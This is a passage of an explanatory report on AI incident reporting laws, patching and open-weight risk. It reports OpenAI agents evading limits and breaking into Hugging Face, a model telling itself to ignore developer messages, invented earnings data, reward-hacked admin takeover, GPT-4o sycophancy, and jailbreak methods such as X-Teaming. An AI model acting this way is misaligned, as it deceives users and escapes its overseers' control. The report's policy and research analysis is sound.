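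The harm was minor compared with the breach at Hugging Face, but the posts were evidence that OpenAI's agents were writing to outside websites. Other developers could have used that evidence to check their own agents. The long delay came after detection, so better monitoring alone would not have prevented it.

On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports of worrying behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how the process works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review and place on one of three tracks:

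| Track | Public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Takes longer, with no fixed deadline |

An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure when it isn't sure how significant an incident is.

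In one of the six reports, an unreleased model wrote summaries for its own later use that included instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model searched for exposed access keys, failed to get the company earnings data it needed, and made the numbers up. In a third case, agents put a workbook on public file-hosting services so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files. A user who relied on the invented earnings could lose money, but none of these events resembles the deaths and disasters that most reporting laws are meant to cover. Voluntary reports may therefore be the only way outsiders learn of them.

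The dates also suggest that a developer can discover a problem months after it occurs. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest incident happened in October 2025, while OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Both can be true if OpenAI found the October behaviour months later.

The third track is the weak point in the process. It generally covers complex cases involving other organisations, so the most serious incidents may end up there. OpenAI has good reasons to allow extra time, because publishing details of an unrepaired flaw could help criminals. It says it may issue a first notice before finishing an investigation. Doing this routinely would inform the public early that something had happened without revealing how to repeat it. The Hugging Face announcement shows that a quick first notice is possible even when another company is involved.

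### Legal duties in California, New York and the EU

Some developers also have a legal duty to report incidents. California's SB 53 has imposed one since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is due to do so from January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty for developers of the most capable models, and its code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
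|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", involving injury, death or catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York: RAISE Act | Developers of similarly large models | A list close to California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
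| EU: AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU: code of practice | Developers of such models that have signed it | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The same authorities |

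California exempts these reports from its public records law and publishes anonymised summaries instead. This protects trade secrets and details of security flaws, but it may also keep the company behind the homework app from ever learning that its supplier reported an incident.

California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The wording of SB 53 makes this understandable. Two of the law's four categories of reportable incident require death or bodily injury, caused either by someone stealing or tampering with a model or by the developer losing control of it. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The agents hurt nobody,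 and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

The remaining category is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around controls, but officials would have had to conclude that they did so by deceiving OpenAI rather than by breaking through its defences, and that the deception showed such a risk.

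Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered some events in which a model acted on its own or a developer's controls failed, if they clearly increased the risk of critical harm. That wording would have given the state a much better case for requiring a report from OpenAI.

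Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under EU law. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The code of practice supports Herbosch's view, because agents that break into another company's live systems fit its category of serious cybersecurity breaches more easily than they fit any of California's categories. The AI Act's own list is harder to apply, because it requires deciding whether stolen code and credentials amount to serious harm to property.

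Herbosch also warns that the duty may not cover future incidents, partly because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued more convincingly that the event was exempt, even though Hugging Face would have suffered much the same harm. The wiki incident exposes a different gap because, as The Next Web notes, it does not fit cleanly into the code's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

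### Near misses and candid reports

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), the AI policy research organisation GovAI recommends widening developers' legal duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to keep specified data, make it easier to tell whose agent did something, plan how to fix the failure and share what they learned. Regulators would check that developers made the fixes. GovAI also suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly.

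The events before the Hugging Face breach are a good reason to include near misses in incident reports. Nobody outside OpenAI had suffered known damage by 27 June, but the company already had evidence that agents could coordinate and get past their limits. Another developer could have used that information to look for message boards on its own systems.

A reporting duty might still not have prevented the breach. If the June alert had been reportable in California, the state's 15-day deadline would have ended on 12 July, the day after agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A 72-hour deadline would have ended on 30 June, early enough for a regulator to ask why the test was still running. But responders would have had to recognise the event as reportable, and they had just decided it wasn't serious enough to stop the run.

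Requiring developers to report every attempt to get around a restriction could cause regulators to miss the serious ones. If one training exercise in 10,000 contains such an attempt, ten million exercises would produce 1,000 reports, many of them about the same trick. Regulators could instead require an immediate report when an agent crosses a boundary or tries a new method, and accept a regular count of failed attempts that used familiar methods.

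Companies have reasons to say as little as possible about incidents. A report could prompt a fine or supply evidence for a lawsuit, and lawyers may advise engineers not to write down a mistake in plain language. Aviation offers a useful precedent for protecting people who report. In the United States, pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

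AI companies have far more money and lawyers than individual pilots, and one company's mistake may affect millions of people. A safe harbour could reward a developer for admitting to risks that it should never have taken. To avoid this, lawmakers could limit how regulators use the report itself but leave the company liable for the harm. They could also withdraw the protection from companies that conceal facts or fail to fix the problem. Hugging Face would then keep any right to compensation, and an engineer could describe what went wrong without giving the regulator a ready-made case for a penalty.

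Independent investigation addresses a different problem, which is that even an honest company may fail to question its own assumptions. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings, and had METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research review the models' behaviour. GovAI says voluntary investigations like these have produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because of their limited scope. If the law required such investigations, the company would no longer decide whether they took place. Investigators would still need access to sensitive code and logs, so it makes sense to reserve these investigations for serious cases.

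Investigators also need evidence that identifies the company responsible. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials and sent traffic through outside services, which made the attack harder to trace. Hugging Face confirmed the connection because its investigation and OpenAI's found the same credentials and the same outside account. If OpenAI had deleted its records, Hugging Face might never have found out who had broken in. Keeping more data creates privacy problems when the records include customers' conversations. Logs from an internal hacking test raise far fewer privacy problems, so a law could require developers to keep those logs for longer.

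### Public databases and the incidents they miss

Public databases let people study failures across many companies. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group published accounts of the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories. A developer planning a photo editor could search either database for past cases of fake nudes and add what it finds to its list of hazards.

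These databases are much less useful for working out how common a harm is. They depend heavily on what journalists and others publish, so they will contain more cases involving famous companies and languages that editors or software can read. If a woman privately persuades her employer to remove a fake picture, the case will probably never be recorded. The databases also do not record how often people used a system without trouble, so a product with 20 entries could be safer than one with two. Public accounts rarely include the logs, model version and system instructions that an engineer would need to find the cause.

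Official reporting misses many of the same cases. California's threshold depends on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but predicts everyday harm poorly. A small developer's image model could fall well below the threshold and still produce thousands of sexual images of real people. The homework company does not train a large model, so SB 53 gives it no duty to report the poisonous experiment. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but a fake nude or a dangerous chemistry answer would rarely qualify.

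Developers of open-weight models may have reporting duties if the models are large enough, but they usually cannot see what happens on other people's computers. A company hosting a copy may have the logs without knowing why the model failed, while the victim may know only that a harmful picture exists. A useful reporting system would accept incomplete reports from developers, hosts and victims, and pass them to whoever can investigate. It would also need to warn other companies running the same model.

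## Patching: how a model or platform already in use is fixed

After investigators find the cause of a problem, engineers have to fix the system while people are still using it. If an ordinary banking app rounds payments the wrong way, correcting one line of code may fix the fault for every customer, and the rest of the app will probably work as before.

The homework app's wrong answer about a poisonous experiment came from billions of parameters that also help the model write essays and solve equations, so engineers have no faulty line of code to fix. They can train the model on a corrected answer, but this slightly changes many parameters. The correction may work for the original question but fail when a student asks it in Spanish. It may also make the model refuse to explain any experiment involving household chemicals.

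Such training also leaves the model's underlying abilities largely in place. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that it usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over those abilities. Knowledge is also hard to remove once a model has learned it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

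### Six kinds of patch

Developers can make quick fixes near the surface of a system or slower fixes at a deeper level. The times in this table are rough and vary with the company and the fault.

| Patch | Typical time | What it covers | Side effects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a feature | Minutes to hours | Every use of the feature on the developer's platform | Harmless uses stop too | Users get the same result through another feature |
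| Change system instructions | Hours | Products that use those instructions | Tone or behaviour may shift elsewhere | A jailbreak gets the model to ignore them |
| Update a filter | Hours to weeks | Traffic that passes through the filter | More harmless requests blocked | Attackers reword or disguise the request |
| Roll back | About a day | Everyone the developer serves | Improvements disappear along with the fault | The old version has faults of its own |
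| Retrain the model | Days to weeks | Every product that moves to the new version | Needless refusals, lost abilities | New attacks reach abilities that remain |
| Change the training data | Months | Every copy of the new model | Gaps in useful knowledge | The model finds the missing information elsewhere |

A developer can use several of these fixes in turn. Suppose the photo company learns that users have found a new way to undress people in pictures. Within an hour it switches off all editing of photographs of people, which also stops customers from brightening a family portrait. That evening it adds an instruction to refuse the new kind of request. This stops most casual users, but a determined user may find a wording that gets around the instruction.

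Over the next week, the company trains its filter on examples of the attack and restores editing, starting with 1% of users. It then adds the same examples to the model's next round of training. The company can remove a cruder fix each time it completes a slower one.

Some patches do not reach every product. If OpenAI changes ChatGPT's instructions, the homework app does not benefit, because it has its own instructions. A retrained model reaches the app once the app switches to it, though the switch can disrupt features that the app's makers built around the old behaviour.

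### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its system instructions and then rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger, reinforced their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Users reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

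OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The software developer Willison (2025) compared the article to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in a model's personality.

OpenAI trains each update partly by having the model write answers, scoring them, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

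An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total, the honest answer wins:

honest: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6

flattering: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3

If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Neither signal is faulty by itself, and their scores for each answer have not changed.

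The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those on behaviour. The safety tests focused on malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that was too agreeable to ordinary ones. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before release.

OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Those users seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence that the update was safe, because flattery can win approval in a trial for the same reason it did in training.

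Some expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored feedback and its own data for two days, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system instructions late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

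People therefore had access to the faulty version for several days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The rollback could not undo any decisions people had made with the model's encouragement. It also did not fix how OpenAI trained its updates, so the company said it would also revise its training methods and system instructions.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even if A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is an indirect measure or testers' impressions. The company said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in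 future and to list their known limitations.

OpenAI made the kind of decision these rules call for when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model was less honest about its work. But under these rules, staff must still judge how much doubt is enough to stop a launch.

### Regression tests and needless refusals

Developers can catch some side effects of a patch with regression tests, which repeat old tests after a change. Each time engineers fix a failure, they add a test for it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend regression tests whenever anyone trains a model further, and they count the lack of a way to roll back as a separate weakness.

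Regression tests find only the problems that somebody has thought to test for, so GPT-4o could pass all of OpenAI's existing tests and still be sycophantic. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. If 20 of 1,000 old jailbreaks work before a patch and 25 work afterwards, the difference could easily be chance. The total can also stay the same when a patch stops five attacks but lets through five others that used to fail. Testers therefore need to repeat the tests and look at individual failures as well as the average.

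Developers also need to test for over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests. The XSTest question set does this with requests that look dangerous but aren't, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making open-weight models safer. One method, MAGIC, trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. It reduced successful attacks on Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, but Ministral then answered 83.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 96%.

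MAGIC did worse on a DeepSeek model. It lowered the success rate of an attack method called X-Teaming only from 98.7% to 97.5%, and the model's score on a hard science test fell from 87.4% to 81.3%. On the Chinese model Qwen, MAGIC cut X-Teaming's success rate from 80.5% to 17%, and the science score rose slightly. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the large ones suggest that developers cannot assume a patch that worked on one model will work on another.

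Thorough testing also takes time, during which the known fault continues to cause harm. A rollback has an advantage here because the developer already has experience of the older version in use, while a retrained model may remove the known fault but introduce an unfamiliar one.

### The attack-and-retrain loop

Many developers use successful attacks as training data. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere proposed a fast way to do this for filters, called "rapid response". They took a few examples of a new jailbreak, used an AI model to write many variations, and trained a filter to block the whole family. MART, also from 2024, applied a similar idea to the model itself by alternating between attacking and training it. Both systems repeated a fixed training procedure, whereas ReSI, which Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026, searches for a new one in each round.

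The loop begins with an original model, a pool of harmful requests and three automated attack methods:

1. **Attack.** Each method turns the requests into attacks on the current model.
2. **Keep the successes.** An AI judge scores the answers. ReSI saves the attacks that produced clearly harmful ones and removes duplicates.
3. **Try small patches.** ReSI tests combinations of attack source and training method, starting with 512 successful attacks for each, and shortlists up to two that reduce the attack success rate the most.
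4. **Train fully.** It repeats the shortlisted training with all the successful attacks from the chosen source. It adjusts the mixture of examples if the results are poor.
5. **Test safety and usefulness.** A new version passes only if it resists attacks better than the current model and stays close to the original model in answering harmless requests and following instructions.
6. **Repeat.** The version with the largest safety gain becomes the current model, and the loop returns to step 1. If no version passes, or the loop reaches its limit on rounds, it stops.

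The comparison with the original model in step 5 prevents small losses from adding up across versions. If each version could answer three percentage points fewer harmless requests than the version before it, the loss could reach nine points after three rounds. If ReSI instead compares every version with the original and applies the same limit, the total loss on that test cannot exceed three points.

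The failures in step 5 also guide the repairs in step 4. If a version refuses too many harmless requests, ReSI adds harmless examples that resemble the attacks to teach the model to tell them apart. If a version gets worse at following instructions, ReSI adds ordinary tasks or trains it more gently. GPT-4o suggests these adjustments, but a fixed program runs the tests and determines which versions pass.

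Zheng and colleagues tested ReSI on four models. The first three columns of results in this table give attack success rates before and after patching, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest questions each model answered.

| Model | Familiar type of attack | H-CoT (not used in training) | X-Teaming (not used in training) | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
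| Qwen | 11.1% → 0.5% | 72% → 4% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral | 85.2% → 2.6% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek | 35.2% → 0.7% | 100% → 0% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin | 2.1% → 0.4% | 82% → 6% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The gains held up against attacks that the models had not met in training. H-CoT tampers with the reasoning that a model writes before answering, while X-Teaming adapts its approach over a conversation. X-Teaming's average success rate fell from 86% to 31%. The best of four leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested for comparison, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave in 57% of the time. (OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, which made three of the four, have since released newer models.)

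The protection was still much weaker against unfamiliar attacks. After patching, fewer than 1% of familiar attacks on the DeepSeek model succeeded, but X-Teaming succeeded more than a third of the time. Even before patching, only 2.1% of familiar attacks on Safin succeeded, yet X-Teaming succeeded in almost two-thirds of cases. A developer that tests a patch only against familiar attacks could badly overestimate how well it works.

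The models mostly kept their other abilities. Three scored at least as well as before on the hard science test, but Ministral's score fell from 71.2% to 66.2%. All four lost roughly one to two percentage points on one measure of following instructions. A developer might accept those losses for a chatbot that attracts many attackers but reject them for a tool that helps doctors read research papers.

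### Whether patching converges

If many jailbreaks exploit the same weaknesses, a model that learns from enough of them may also resist new ones. Each round of patching would then leave attackers with less to find. ReSI's results against unseen attacks support this view, as does the increase from minutes to hours in the time AISI's experts needed to break a leading system.

The opposing view is that developers always lag behind attackers, because an attacker can study the patched system and design a new attack, while the developer has to guess what it will be. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, which found that stronger attacks adapted to the defence got past protections against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. New features, such as reading images or browsing the web, also give attackers routes that no earlier patch was designed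 to close.

ReSI also stopped improving the models while they were still fairly easy to break. It accepted one round of changes for Safin, two for Qwen and Ministral, and three for DeepSeek, after which no new version passed the tests. X-Teaming still succeeded between 17% and 43% of the time. Different training methods, or a looser limit on lost usefulness, might have allowed further improvement.

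The tests on unseen attacks, H-CoT and X-Teaming, can't show how the patched models would fare against an expert who studied the finished patch and invented a new method to beat it. Researchers published both attacks in 2025, before anyone patched these models. X-Teaming is still a demanding test, because it adjusts to the model during a conversation.

Patching can reduce harm even if it never eliminates every vulnerability. Suppose attackers find a new working jailbreak every 30 days, and the developer takes six days to notice and fix each one. The system is then exposed 20% of the time. If the developer cuts the delay to one day, exposure falls to about 3%, even though attackers find just as many jailbreaks.

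That would prevent most of the damage from a photo editor, where the harm grows with the number of pictures people make. It helps less with a biological weapon, because one successful attempt while the system is exposed could be enough. For such dangers, a developer needs several protections, so that the others still work while one is broken.

The dispute is partly about how much effort an attack takes. If each patch makes the next attack harder to find, most attackers will eventually give up, even if a few never do. Automated attackers, however, make the search easier. AISI's result is encouraging, but it covers only two systems. Repeating the measurement after every major patch, with attackers who use the best current tools, would show much more clearly whether developers are making their systems harder to attack.

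### Why open-weight models need protection before release

All of these patches work best when the developer controls the only copies of the model. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o rollback with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. OpenAI could return ChatGPT's users to an earlier GPT-4o within about a day. Users download gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop them using or sharing their copies.

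The developer of an open-weight model can publish a retrained version, but users don't have to switch to it. Some deliberately train the safeguards out of their copies, and thousands of text models modified this way are already circulating. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

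Patches to open-weight models still have some value. Many people use these models through a hosting company, which can install a safer version or stop offering a dangerous one. This makes the faulty version harder to find and protects users who don't intend to misuse it. It does little to stop someone who deliberately keeps an old copy.

Changing the training data before release gives the protection most likely to survive in downloaded copies. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A filter that needed little compute first flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms and let through the rest, more than 90% of the total. In one version, a small AI classifier then examined some of the flagged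 documents to avoid throwing away ordinary science.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, using 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

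But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. An agent that can browse the web may therefore find much of the information its developer filtered out.

Casper and colleagues also found mixed evidence from other experiments. Filtering seems to work when it removes a whole area of science or engineering, but it works less well for narrow scientific topics and for general habits such as toxic language. Flattery is also a habit, so filtering would probably not have prevented the GPT-4o failure.

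Mistakes in filtering are expensive because developers may discover them only at the end of a long training run and have to retrain the model from scratch. A developer of an open-weight model also needs to find these mistakes before release, since later versions cannot replace copies that people have already downloaded.

One precaution is to release the model in stages. The developer first offers the model through its own app or API, where the developer can watch for unexpected uses, and publishes the parameters later. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how government testers in Britain and the United States examined its hacking abilities in between. The testers gave K3 initial access to a deliberately vulnerable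 simulated network, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Moonshot published the parameters 11 days later, which left little time for problems to emerge first. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within a few days, but ten weeks passed between the first note on its agents' message board and the discovery that the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

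### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to limit its next model's hacking ability by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. The company released the model through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the parameters in November.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as training progressed. The company traced this to security content in its general training data and to security exercises later in training. It removed the security material from both stages but kept ordinary programming tasks.

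To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. Each had up to three attempts at exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reduced K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 by only 9.5 of 57.2 percentage points, or about a sixth, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

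Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a fault already has much of the skill needed to exploit it. Casper and colleagues describe filtering such closely connected abilities as an open question. Moonshot AI also started filtering later in training than O'Brien and colleagues did. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the new model began with whatever K3 had already learned.

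Moonshot said it did not want an open release to extend the limits of what AI could do in hacking, which is a more modest aim than making the model safe. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example when they check old software that rarely gets a security review. By Moonshot's count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so the extra danger from releasing K3.1 Pro may have been limited. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to a rival, and the ability available to anyone with the hardware keeps rising.

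Outside tests support Moonshot's claim that it is only slightly behind the leading closed models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. In June, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted organisations. About five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well in those tests, and Moonshot could not recall it.

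## Why the developer's work sets the level of harm for everyone

Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro got whatever hacking ability Moonshot had left in it. A company that uses a model through an API also gets the model as the developer built it, although the developer can still change it later. In both cases, the developer's choices largely determine the baseline harm, meaning how often and how badly a system would hurt people if no deployer or user added protections.

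The argument for making developers responsible for this baseline has four steps. First, even a tiny failure rate affects many people when a model is popular. Second, products built on a model inherit its faults. Third, only the developer can retrain the model. Fourth, a developer that expects its customers to handle safety may profit by doing less itself. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

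### A small share of a billion people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. By September 2026 more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Applying the older shares to the newer total gives a rough idea of the scale:

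| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Out of one billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

The true numbers could be quite different. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved and its users changed. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total. The counts will also include some false alarms. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged seven in every 10,000 users as suicidal, those users would make up almost half of the 0.15%. But the 0.15% also leaves out people who hide their intentions or only hint at them.

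These shares describe ChatGPT's users. They do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, that it answered badly or that anyone came to harm. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any service with a billion users will have many users who experience them.

Estimating how much harm follows from users' distress also requires knowing how often the model responds badly. OpenAI has published results from more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which automated graders judged 91% of GPT-5's responses acceptable after an update, up from 77%. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the remaining 9% is not an error rate for ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that the update and other new safeguards had cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm in real traffic by 65%, but it did not estimate the rate itself.

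An invented failure rate shows what such a change could mean. Suppose 2% of the 1.5 million people with explicit signs of suicidal intent get an unsatisfactory response in a given week:

1,500,000 × 0.02 = 30,000 people

A 65% reduction would bring this down to 10,500, so a single update would spare 19,500 people a week from a poor response without their having to do anything. Many of those responses might have done no harm, for example if they were kind but didn't mention a helpline. But even if only one in 1,000 contributed to serious harm, the update would prevent about 20 such cases a week.

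A large user base also multiplies the effects of excessive caution. If a new safeguard wrongly interrupted 0.1% of users, it would affect a million people a week, some of whom might have been getting useful support. Developers with this many users therefore have reason to measure both kinds of error carefully, rather than simply making their models refuse more.

### When two products share a fault

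Suppose a student doubts an answer from the homework app and checks it in a second app. Each app gets 200 of every 10,000 questions wrong. If the two apps' errors are unrelated, the second app will also get about 2% of those 200 wrong, so both will fail on only about four questions in 10,000.

Now suppose both apps run on the same model, and the model causes half of each app's errors. Both apps will get those 100 questions wrong. Each app's other 100 errors come from its own instructions or search tools, and the two sets will overlap on about one question. The student will get two wrong answers on about 101 questions, 25 times as many as before, although neither app has become less accurate.

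Researchers call this dependence on one system "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of farming a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. It doesn't necessarily increase the average number of errors, but it makes them happen together and reduces the value of a second opinion. If a school buys two apps in case one fails, both may have the same fault.

Sharing a model also has an advantage. If the developer fixes the 100 shared errors, both apps improve once they move to the new version. With separate models, two developers would each have to find and fix their own errors.

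Products built on different models can also share faults, just as one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, published a test for such faults in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in mental health crises and 77 versions of models from several companies. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce defined with clinical experts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 all reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 69% to 82% of the conversations.

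Similar averages do not prove that the models failed in the same conversations. If three models each failed 75% of the time independently, all three would still fail together in 42% of cases, so only a higher figure would suggest correlated errors. Transluce reused its 157 simulated users to compare models and has published the transcripts, so other researchers can check for such errors.

The results also show that a deployer's choice of supplier matters. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model. A company that picked the worst of them could expose its users to this behaviour 18 times as often as one that picked the best. After choosing a model, a deployer is limited in what it can do because it inherits the model's behaviour.

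It is less certain how closely a product resembles the underlying model. Transluce, which had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared the companies' chatbot apps with the APIs that deployers use. It found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners directing people to crisis services. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT behaved very differently in the app and through the API, and concluded that testing through the API alone was not enough.

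Both findings could be correct if an app makes some behaviours better and others worse. A company that builds on the API should expect to inherit much of the model's behaviour, but it still needs to test the finished product. It may also have to add crisis banners itself.

### What only the developer can change

OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides the company's safety work into four stages: choosing the training data, training the model's behaviour, testing it before release, and monitoring it in use. A company that builds on a closed model gets the model after the first three stages and can't start again with different data or training.

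Some failures begin with what a developer rewards during training. In one task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no setting for this, but the agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The training system rewarded the result. OpenAI found that similar probing of forbidden systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face incident.

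The homework company could tell its agent never to do such a thing, but only OpenAI could find the faulty reward, correct it and retrain the model so that every customer started with a model less likely to break the rules.

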